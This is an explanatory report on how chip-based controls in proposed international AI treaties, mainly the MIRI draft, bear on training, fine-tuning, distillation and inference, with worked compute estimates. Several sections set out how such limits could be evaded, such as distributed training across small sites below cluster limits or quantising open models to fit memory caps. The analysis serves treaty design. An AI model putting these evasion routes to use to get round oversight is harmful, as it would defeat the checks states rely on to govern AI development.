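# What chip controls in an AI treaty can and cannot reach: training, fine-tuning, distillation and inference

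## What would a compute-based AI treaty control, and at which stage of a model's life?

A compute-based AI treaty is a proposed international agreement that would limit AI development by controlling the hardware that supplies its computing power, or "compute". This hardware is a fairly narrow class of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, which AI developers install in data centres by the thousand. No such treaty is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals as still concepts or, at most, matters of early negotiation. But researchers have published several detailed drafts and plans since 2023. These take much of their approach from nuclear and chemical arms control, in which states declare what they hold, accept safeguards on it and let inspectors in.

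That machinery suits physical objects such as chips, which an inspector can count much like missiles. But a trained AI model is a file of numbers, known as weights, and whoever has the file can run, copy or alter it. A clause about chips might therefore impose strict limits at one stage of a model's life and have little effect at another.

### From pre-training to inference

The Chinese company DeepSeek has released the weights of its main models, which makes its work easy to follow. DeepSeek-V3, like most large language models, started with pre-training, the first and usually the largest training run. Chips process a very large dataset, mostly text, while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Developers measure a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. According to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024),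 in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, that total depends on the number of weights, the volume of data, the number of passes over the data and the training algorithm. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put V3's total at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. The run produces one file, which in the largest models holds hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and the chips are then free for other work.

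Post-training is any further training of an existing model. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. DeepSeek relied mainly on reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering. Scher and colleagues put R1's total training compute at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Subtracting V3's figure from R1's does not show how much compute post-training used, because both figures are rough. Post-training requires an existing weights file and either examples or gradable tasks, and it produces an altered copy while leaving the original unchanged. Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that this stage typically takes much less compute than pre-training, but that was before R1 and the other reasoning models,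 so it is a poor guide to current practice.

DeepSeek also used R1 as a teacher, training smaller "student" models on its answers, a method researchers call distillation. Chips perform operations both to produce the teacher's answers and to train the student on them. The result is a second weights file with some of the teacher's ability, and the teacher does not change. Training the student requires the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so the two steps can take place on different continents under different owners. To somebody monitoring the chips, producing the answers looks like ordinary use of a model, and training the student looks like an ordinary training run, often a small one.

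Inference means running a finished model to get outputs, without changing its weights. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but widely used services answer a great many people. Sastry and colleagues judged that inference already accounted for most AI computing, and cited an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that it made up 90% of the division's workload. Inference as a whole therefore fills data centres, but running a single copy of a model takes fairly little hardware and leaves no trace in the weights file.

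### Why the drafters chose chips

Treaty drafters could in principle have targeted any ingredient of AI, usually listed as data, algorithms, compute and the people who combine them. Later drafts repeat the case for targeting compute from Sastry and colleagues, who credited a 2018 work by T. Hwang with raising the subject early. Their argument rests on four properties of chips.

Chips are detectable because training at scale takes thousands of them, in buildings that can cover several football fields and need large amounts of power and cooling. They are excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and computing time taken up by one user is unavailable to others. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed, memory and networking. Few firms make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips,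 according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board that restates this argument. TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Scher and colleagues note, however, that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

Sastry and colleagues graded the alternatives on the same four properties, and only compute scored high on all of them. Algorithms scored low on detectability and excludability. Data scored low on detectability and concentration of supply, and talent is hard to quantify. The trained model scored low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability. It scored high only on concentration, because only some tens of organisations work at the frontier. Copying a file takes almost no effort, and once somebody has downloaded it, taking the original offline doesn't remove the copy. The US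 government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, published in May 2026, gives much the same reason for controlling hardware, which is that software is considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nuclear weapons.

These controls could help only if ordinary computers can't replace AI chips, and so far they can't, at least not at a useful scale. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) reports that the largest successful decentralised training run, linking machines in different places, has reached about 0.1% of the size of a frontier run, and even that run used AI chips.

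Most product regulation restricts harmful use, but Sastry and colleagues argued that AI also needs rules on development, because nobody could reliably find all the copies of a finished model. A copy runs on relatively little compute, people can share weights online, and thieves can take weights that a developer meant to keep. Even a small deployment might do wide damage, for instance if somebody used it to design a pathogen. Sastry and colleagues concluded that compute is probably the most feasible development input to track.

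The argument is sound but limited, because the four properties belong to hardware. They apply to an activity only to the extent that it needs a lot of hardware, and they apply best when that hardware is in one place. The ease of running a copy of a model is the reason to intervene early, but it is also a reason to expect little from chip controls once a copy is outside its developer's control.

### Denying an activity and seeing it

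Here, "hardware leverage" means how much a rule on chips can do about a given activity. It covers two separate powers. One is to prevent or delay the activity by withholding the necessary chips or switching them off. The other is to detect the activity in time for other states to respond. Sastry and colleagues also distinguish enforcement from visibility.

A treaty can have the power to restrict an activity without the power to detect it, or the reverse. An export ban can keep chips out of a country without showing what the country does with the chips it already has. A registry records where the hardware is but doesn't stop anyone from using it. Finding a data centre doesn't show what is running inside, because most data centres mix AI work with other work and the building looks the same either way. Some activities can escape both restriction and detection, such as running a downloaded model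 on a handful of chips in an office.

A compute threshold, the quantity above which a violation becomes possible, can be set in total operations (FLOP) or in processing speed (FLOP per second), according to the survey of verification mechanisms in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). An inspector can work out speed from a list of chips, but establishing the total for a particular run requires knowing what the chips did and for how long. The MIRI draft uses both units. It caps the speed of unmonitored hardware so that reaching a forbidden total on it would take impractically long.

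### The drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, November 2023), the earliest treaty text considered here, sets a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 FLOP and a "Danger Threshold" at 10^21, above which developers and users must follow regulations and safeguards. States would have to ban the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any system above the moratorium threshold, which on paper covers every stage of a model's life. GPT-4, on the market since that spring, had taken more than 10^25 FLOP by MIRI's account, so the treaty would have outlawed possessing or using an existing commercial product. Monitoring is much narrower than the ban, since Article V has states report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the treaty offers no comparable way to find a model file. The closest it comes to a control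 on inference is an example in Article IV, under which a state's emergency plan might include withdrawing access to a model that a company serves over the internet.

MIRI's agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, is longer and more precise, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The agreement aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the monitoring and adjust the limits. Miotti would ban the use of large models, but Scher and colleagues would leave existing models in service and focus on training because, they say, controls on inference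 would require more invasive measures. They concede that governance would have to cover inference too if somebody trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running.

"AI 2040: Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario rather than a treaty text, and its forecasters offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones (an estimated 98.5% of them could be found) and move nearly all of these into data centres that each side may audit. Training continues under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate. The hardware controls serve a different purpose than they do for MIRI, which is mainly to let each side see that the other is keeping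 to the shared pace. The plan also keeps the weights of new models inside guarded buildings, with outgoing connections so slow that stealing a model over the network would take decades. If that worked, those models could run only in these buildings, so control of the chips would extend to inference on them, though not on models whose weights are already public.

Other proposals are less detailed. Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), suggests an international agency to harmonise national rules and a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which states without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. Ramiah and colleagues have proposed a "Global Compute Pause Button". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that all of these proposals depend on tools, such as on-chip metering and cryptographic proofs about training, that are not yet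 good enough to build a regime on.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI numbers are the most specific available, and most of the questions about phases depend on them. Scher and colleagues call them best guesses that would need further study.

| Limit | Level | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP in a training run | The state reports the run in advance; US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it; monitoring follows |
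| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP in a post-training run | Ban |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP in any training run | Ban |
| Covered chip cluster | 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or 1,280 GB of accelerator memory | The state declares the cluster and places it in a monitored facility |

An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a task. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the limit of sixteen, so a third in the same building would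 exceed it. Two servers would take about a week to reach the Monitored Threshold and about two years to reach the Strict Threshold.

The ban on training starts at 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they used compute as a proxy. They set the threshold below the state of the art in August 2025 to leave a margin for better algorithms, which let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations each year. The Coalition Technical Body could license exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

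The draft defines a "training run" as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, so its FLOP limits do not cover any amount of inference. It does not define distillation separately. Training the student counts, at the size of the student's own run, but running the teacher changes no weights and on a plain reading does not count. The draft also treats all further training of models that predate the agreement as post-training, which is subject to the stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them had public weights. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty can stop people from using those weights, and they aim only to prevent large modifications. The articles on definitions and training contain no rule for adding up successive runs on the same weights, so taken literally they give each run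 the full allowance.

A treaty also needs to define "FLOP" carefully. Miotti defines it as a 32-bit operation, but developers increasingly train in lower-precision formats, so someone could argue that almost none of the operations in most modern training count. The MIRI text counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the number of operations in the developer's chosen format, whichever is higher.

The draft holds states to these limits through three kinds of provision borrowed from older arms control agreements: declarations, safeguards on chips, and inspections. Article V gives each state 120 days to locate its covered clusters and file a register of them, with chip types, quantities and serial numbers where available. The state must then update the register at least every 90 days. Under Article VI, monitors follow each new AI chip from fabrication through sale to installation, and Article VII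 provides for on-chip mechanisms that could report on a chip's use or disable it. Inspections include a continuous presence at declared facilities, and Article X also lets a state request challenge inspections at short notice. If the Coalition Technical Body cannot get sufficient assurance about what a set of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off.

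## Why do chip controls bind on a large training run?

A large training run takes more arithmetic than a small set of chips can finish in a useful amount of time. If inspectors can stop anyone from gathering enough chips unnoticed, they can therefore prevent a forbidden run without having to catch it in progress. They can calculate how many chips such a run would need.

### From parameters to years

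The usual estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, the chips multiply every parameter by some value and add the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

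In a "mixture of experts" model, only part of the network works on any one token, so N counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a model of this kind, with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This matches the total DeepSeek reported, which the MIRI paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses for comparison.

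The time a run takes is

time = C ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips actually achieve. They lose the rest waiting for data and for one another.

Scher and colleagues calculated how long training would take on the largest cluster that their draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed, so sixteen of them at 50% utilisation perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate, it would take 7.3 days to reach the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24. These assumptions favour whoever is training the model. With 16-bit numbers, both times double.

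The same sixteen chips would need six years for a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's round figure for DeepSeek-V3. AI chips typically stay in service for only a few years, so they might not last that long. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take two centuries on sixteen chips and about four months on 10,000.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Can states locate it? |
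|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 6 years | 200 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 4 months | 1 year | 32 years | Below this size, perhaps quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 5 weeks | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.5 days | 4 months | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 8 hours | 12 days | Yes |

Completing 10^26 FLOP within a year takes more than 3,000 H100s, which is close to the size that Scher and colleagues judge intelligence services can probably find (last column). A hundred H100s can complete 10^24 FLOP in four months. The draft's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, so it is harder to police than a ban set at the frontier would be. It depends on finding clusters of a few hundred chips, and the drafters are least confident about detecting clusters of that size.

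### Signs of a large cluster

Power use is the hardest sign of a large training run to conceal. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car uses. Ten thousand need 7 megawatts and a hundred thousand need 70, and the cooling system must remove all of that heat from the building. For this reason, Rahman considers frontier-scale data centres impossible to hide from grid monitoring and satellite images.

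Large chip purchases also leave a trail. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 10,000 of them cost more than $300 million, excluding the building. Distributors keep sales records, and investigators can interview the fairly small number of technicians who know how to build data centers for this many chips.

Developers put all the chips in one building mainly because the chips need a fast network between them. In ordinary training, groups of chips work through separate batches of text, and after every batch they have to combine their gradients, which are lists of proposed adjustments with one number for each parameter. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, that list takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. A data-centre link running at 400 gigabits per second carries it in 16 seconds. A consumer connection running at 100 megabits per second would take 18 hours,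 and a training run requires many thousands of these exchanges.

Scher and colleagues expect the search for large data centres to take days or weeks. For those below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, they rely on each country's own authorities, with international inspectors watching. The authorities could demand reports from owners, examine financial records and send in the police. These methods work against a private company that hides chips from its government, but much less well if the government is doing the hiding. Scher and colleagues concede that a state could deliberately undermine its own search.

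Plan A relies on an estimate that states could locate 98.5% of existing chips. For every million H100-equivalents in the world, the missing 1.5% would be 15,000, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under three months if someone gathered them in one place. But the cluster's power draw and heat could reveal it, so the missing chips are less dangerous than their number suggests.

### What happens when a government withholds chips

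The best recent evidence that withholding chips slows developers comes from American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips abroad. As late as 6 November 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described the Chinese developer as looking to rent chips in Europe. American law did not then prevent cloud companies from renting them out.

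A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November narrows that route. The department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its numbers. Data centres networked to share work as a unified whole count as one. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

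At 15,824 units per H100, the threshold equals about 758 H100-equivalents, or 47 times the cluster limit in the MIRI draft. On the assumptions used above, a cluster of that size would finish a DeepSeek-V3-scale run in under seven weeks but would need more than four years for 10^26 FLOP. The rule therefore heavily constrains frontier-sized runs but leaves room for smaller ones. The rule also formally withdraws an export classification for model weights. That classification was part of a January 2025 regulation that the government said in May 2025 it would not enforce. In effect, the United States has made the same choice as the treaty drafters, tightening controls on chips and dropping them on model weights.

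Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. One source said the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Data-centre operators in Asia have begun to approach American clients to replace Chinese demand.

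This is decent evidence of delay, though it comes only a week after the rule took effect and is mostly what people inside the companies expect. The Business Times also attributes part of Z.AI's delay to OpenAI and Anthropic making it harder to train on their models' answers, which has nothing to do with chips. Moonshot would also lose capacity for experiments and for serving customers, so a doubled interval doesn't measure the effect on training runs alone.

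A company can still make progress while a release is delayed. During the delay to GLM-5.5, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times larger. If so, Z.AI partly made up for its chip shortage by using its chips more efficiently, and companies restricted by a treaty would do the same.

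### Falling compute requirements

Better model designs, training methods and data keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Scher and colleagues assume this requirement falls threefold each year, a rate they take from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates a rate of about sixfold a year.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took less than a sixth of that and did at least as well on common tests. By this rough check, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of nearly three a year. The true rate was probably higher, since V3 was the better model on many tests.

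Over three years, the lower rate multiplies to 27 and the higher one to 216. If a treaty fixes its ban at 10^24 FLOP and research continues at either pace, the same number of operations buys more ability each year:

| Years after the treaty starts | What 10^24 FLOP is worth at 3-fold, in starting-year FLOP | The same at 6-fold | Time for 16 H100s to match DeepSeek-V3 at 3-fold | The same at 6-fold |
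|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 6 years | 6 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 2 years | 1 year |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 8 months | 2 months |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 81 days | 10 days |

At the lower rate, a legal run in the third year would be equivalent, in starting-year terms, to a larger training run than GPT-4's. At the higher rate, it would be equivalent to three times GPT-5's training run, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

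The Coalition Technical Body could respond by lowering the limits. Its Director-General may change them immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. To keep the permitted ability constant for three years, the ban's threshold would have to drop to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP at the lower rate, or 5 × 10^21 at the higher, which is below the level at which the draft requires any oversight.

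The cluster limit causes more trouble, because it would have to shrink in the same proportion. Sixteen H100s would become 0.6 of one chip at the lower rate and 0.07 at the higher, which is less than a single high-end gaming card. Scher and colleagues write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them, and that doing so would be morally undesirable. This is why they would also restrict research into better algorithms.

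If those restrictions worked, progress would be slower than either historical rate, since both come from years of open competition with plentiful hardware, but nobody has measured how much slower. A sudden jump would also be harder to handle than steady improvement. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs 7.2-fold on its own, equivalent to about two years of progress.

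Anthropic has since given a more direct reason for doubt. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably less. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, although he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish said around the same time that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

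In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and noted that the figure includes post-training. The worry concerns Plan A in particular, which would make algorithmic advances public on the theory that every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored. If frontier models need less hardware than the plan's designers assumed, that theory fails sooner. Another commenter concluded that covert projects are easier than the plan allows for, so a pause could not last as long.

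Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that with this year's improvements an equally able model would take about 10^26. These are an outsider's inferences from published curves, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. A run of 10^26 FLOP still takes 10,000 H100s about four months, and even a run a tenth that size would take sixteen H100s (two servers) twenty years. Anthropic's disclosure implies that a mid-sized secret data centre could train a frontier model, but that a laboratory with two servers could not.

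It weakens high legal thresholds more than low ones. California's SB 53 regulates developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and an American executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required reporting above the same figure. Most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below it. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 and the MIRI draft uses 10^24, so both would cover models trained with less compute.

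A treaty could instead limit something closer to ability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a newly pre-trained model predicts text. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a given milestone. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit, because they lower the loss along with the compute. But Kaplan points out that pre-training loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. An inspector can also count chips without the operator's help, but cannot learn a model's loss from outside the laboratory, because someone has to test the model.

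### Training spread over many small sites

All the calculations for sixteen chips assume that no other chips work with them. Distributed training splits a run among sites linked by ordinary internet connections, and it has become much more practical since 2023.

The key method is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training). Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps without exchanging data with the others. The sites then average their changes and repeat the process from the combined result. They can also compress the updates they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run organised over the internet in which updates were exchanged only every 30 steps and compressed more than 146-fold. Together, these savings cut the traffic by a factor of over 4,000.

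MIRI had more or less expected this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicted that developers could probably combine two 100-fold savings for a 10,000-fold reduction, and warned that such gains would undermine any rule that tries to prevent training by limiting the bandwidth between chips.

Large companies are working on the same problem. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google researchers, describes a version of DiLoCo that tolerates failures and mixed types of chip. The survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It used 236 times less bandwidth than conventional distributed training, and the model matched the quality of one trained in a single data centre.

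The training runs volunteers and start-ups have done over the internet are still small by frontier standards. The totals below come from the 6 × N × D formula.

| Run | Parameters and tokens | Compute | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion, 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100s in total |
| Psyche Consilience (2025) | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved participants |
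| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Open to anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion, 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards |

Covenant-72B was the largest such run when it appeared. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues caution that differences in data make the comparison imperfect, but there is no sign that the internet connections ruined the result. The run used roughly half the compute at which the MIRI draft would ban it. It would still have been hard to miss under that draft, because eight B200s amount to about 18 H100-equivalents, so every participating site would have been a covered chip cluster by itself.

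Pluralis-8B used much less powerful equipment. *Agora* (2026) describes how contributors joined and left freely over 40 days while the system divided the model among them, so no single party ever held the complete weights. The run passed the draft's Monitored Threshold without a data centre doing most of the computation, which should worry anyone who expects that threshold to catch every run above it. But the total amount of computation was modest. Eight H100s in one server, at MIRI's assumed speed and utilisation, would have done it in about the same time.

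Rahman built a simulator to see how the losses grow with scale. Letting the sites work separately between exchanges wastes 2 to 10% of the compute in the cases he modelled, and compression wastes about 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging the work of many sites that have learned from different text. Averaging alone leaves between 15 and 90% of the compute's value, and less as sites are added. Small sites also have little memory, which pushes a developer towards training too small a model on too much text. With consumer-grade connections, reaching 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much as it would in one data centre. A model trained this way with 10^26 FLOP would be about as good as one trained in a single data centre with 2 × 10^25.

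Rahman concludes from these figures that a well-funded developer could exceed the Strict Threshold within two years while keeping every site below the 16-chip limit. Pre-training is the hardest phase to distribute, so he expects fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to be easier.

Such a run would still be illegal under the MIRI draft, because sites that work together count as one cluster and owners may not split up a cluster to avoid declaring it. The American export rule treats linked data centres in a similar way. The draft's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes per cluster also makes such a run harder, because each site has to hold a copy of the model or share one with other sites, which makes training even less efficient. DeepSeek-V3's weights would take up 1,342 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and training needs additional memory for working data.

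Violations are hard to discover. A site with two servers has no distinctive heat or power signature, and inspectors who found one might be unable to prove that it was part of something larger. Rahman recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protection, which depend on records and people rather than on satellite imagery. Rahman also recommends limits on both the speed and memory of clusters.

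So the 16-chip limit does not physically prevent distributed training runs near 10^24 FLOP, and the two-year figure holds only if the authorities can also trace chips in small lots. Frontier-sized runs are harder to carry out this way, because the losses add up and a violator would have to buy, house and staff a very large number of sites without any employee revealing the project. Linking large data centres is more efficient but would not hide the run. A 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov, which Rahman cites, imagined 23 of them joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts. Scher and colleagues suggest that the cluster limit may have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. That would force a violator to use more sites, but the authorities would have to look for smaller ones, and they already expect to struggle to find sites with fewer than a hundred chips.

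## Why do they bind so weakly on running a model that already exists?

Sixteen H100s would need about six years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, but they can start running the finished model as soon as someone copies it onto them. Running a model takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training it, and no single user needs close to the 14.8 trillion tokens used in training.

### DeepSeek-V3 on two servers

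To run a model at a useful speed, an operator has to fit its weights into the chips' own memory. At 8 bits (one byte) each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes. The MIRI draft lets operators keep up to sixteen H100s in a cluster without declaring it. Sixteen H100s, in two servers, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 609 gigabytes for storing intermediate results from conversations. Rounded to 4 bits each, the weights take up 336 gigabytes and fit in one server.

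Of the six operations per active parameter that training takes for each token, running the model takes only the first two, so

tokens per second = (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters)

V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so each token takes 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP. Sixteen H100s at 50% utilisation (1.58 × 10^16 operations per second) could generate about 214,000 tokens per second, or 18 billion a day.

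Real services generate far fewer tokens than that, mainly because of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second. A model generates one token at a time, and the chips must read all the active weights for each one. Reading 37 gigabytes of weights takes one H100 about 11 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.04 milliseconds. With only one user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

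Operators reduce this waste by serving hundreds of conversations together, so the chips read the weights once for all of them. But each conversation adds intermediate results that the chips must store and read, and the chips also lose time exchanging data. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that each eight-chip server in its service wrote about 14,800 tokens per second. It used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Two such servers would write about 30,000 tokens per second, 7% of what their top arithmetic speed would allow. DeepSeek gained some efficiency by spreading the model over many servers, so an isolated pair would probably write fewer.

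Even so, 30,000 tokens per second is enough for 1,500 simultaneous conversations at 20 tokens per second each, which is faster than most people read. An operator could run all of these conversations without declaring any chips.

### The leading open-weight models of late 2026

The draft's memory limit does affect the very largest models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, as the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) points out that being able to download such a model is far from being able to run it at home. The weights take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and still about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits.

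That is about 120 gigabytes more than two H100 servers can hold. A third server would make enough room, but the state would then have to declare the cluster.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Weights at 8 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Fits in 1,280 GB? | Arithmetic ceiling on 16 H100s at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 671 GB | 336 GB | Yes | 214,000 tokens per second |
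| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | 1,100 GB | 550 GB | Yes | 144,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | No | 76,000 if it fitted |

Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, does fit within the memory limit. Raschka measured how far each model trailed the closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. An operator who respects the limit therefore gives up at most about three months of progress, and less if a better model than Ergo also fits.

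Operators can also get round the memory limit. Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up 1,050 gigabytes at 3 bits per weight, with some loss of accuracy. The draft counts only accelerator memory, so on a plain reading an operator could keep part of the model in the servers' ordinary memory and accept much slower answers. Scher and colleagues included the memory limit to hinder distributed training, and its effect on inference is a by-product.

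Even a single consumer graphics card can run open models that are a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. No treaty draft proposes to register the gaming computers that contain such cards.

### Copying removes the scarce step

A developer has to gather the chips for a large training run only once per model. Anyone who later gets the model file benefits from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training without doing any of it, and needs only enough chips to run the model.

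Generating a billion tokens with a copy of DeepSeek-V3, about as much text as 7,500 novels, takes 7.4 × 10^19 FLOP. That is about 1/45,000 of the compute used to train the model. Copying the model file over a one-gigabit connection takes an hour and a half.

A trained model can be copied without another training run. The nuclear treaties that the drafters borrow from don't have this problem. Each additional bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so inspectors who track the material also limit the number of bombs.

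### Published, stolen and closed weights

How much a treaty can still do about a finished model depends largely on who has the file.

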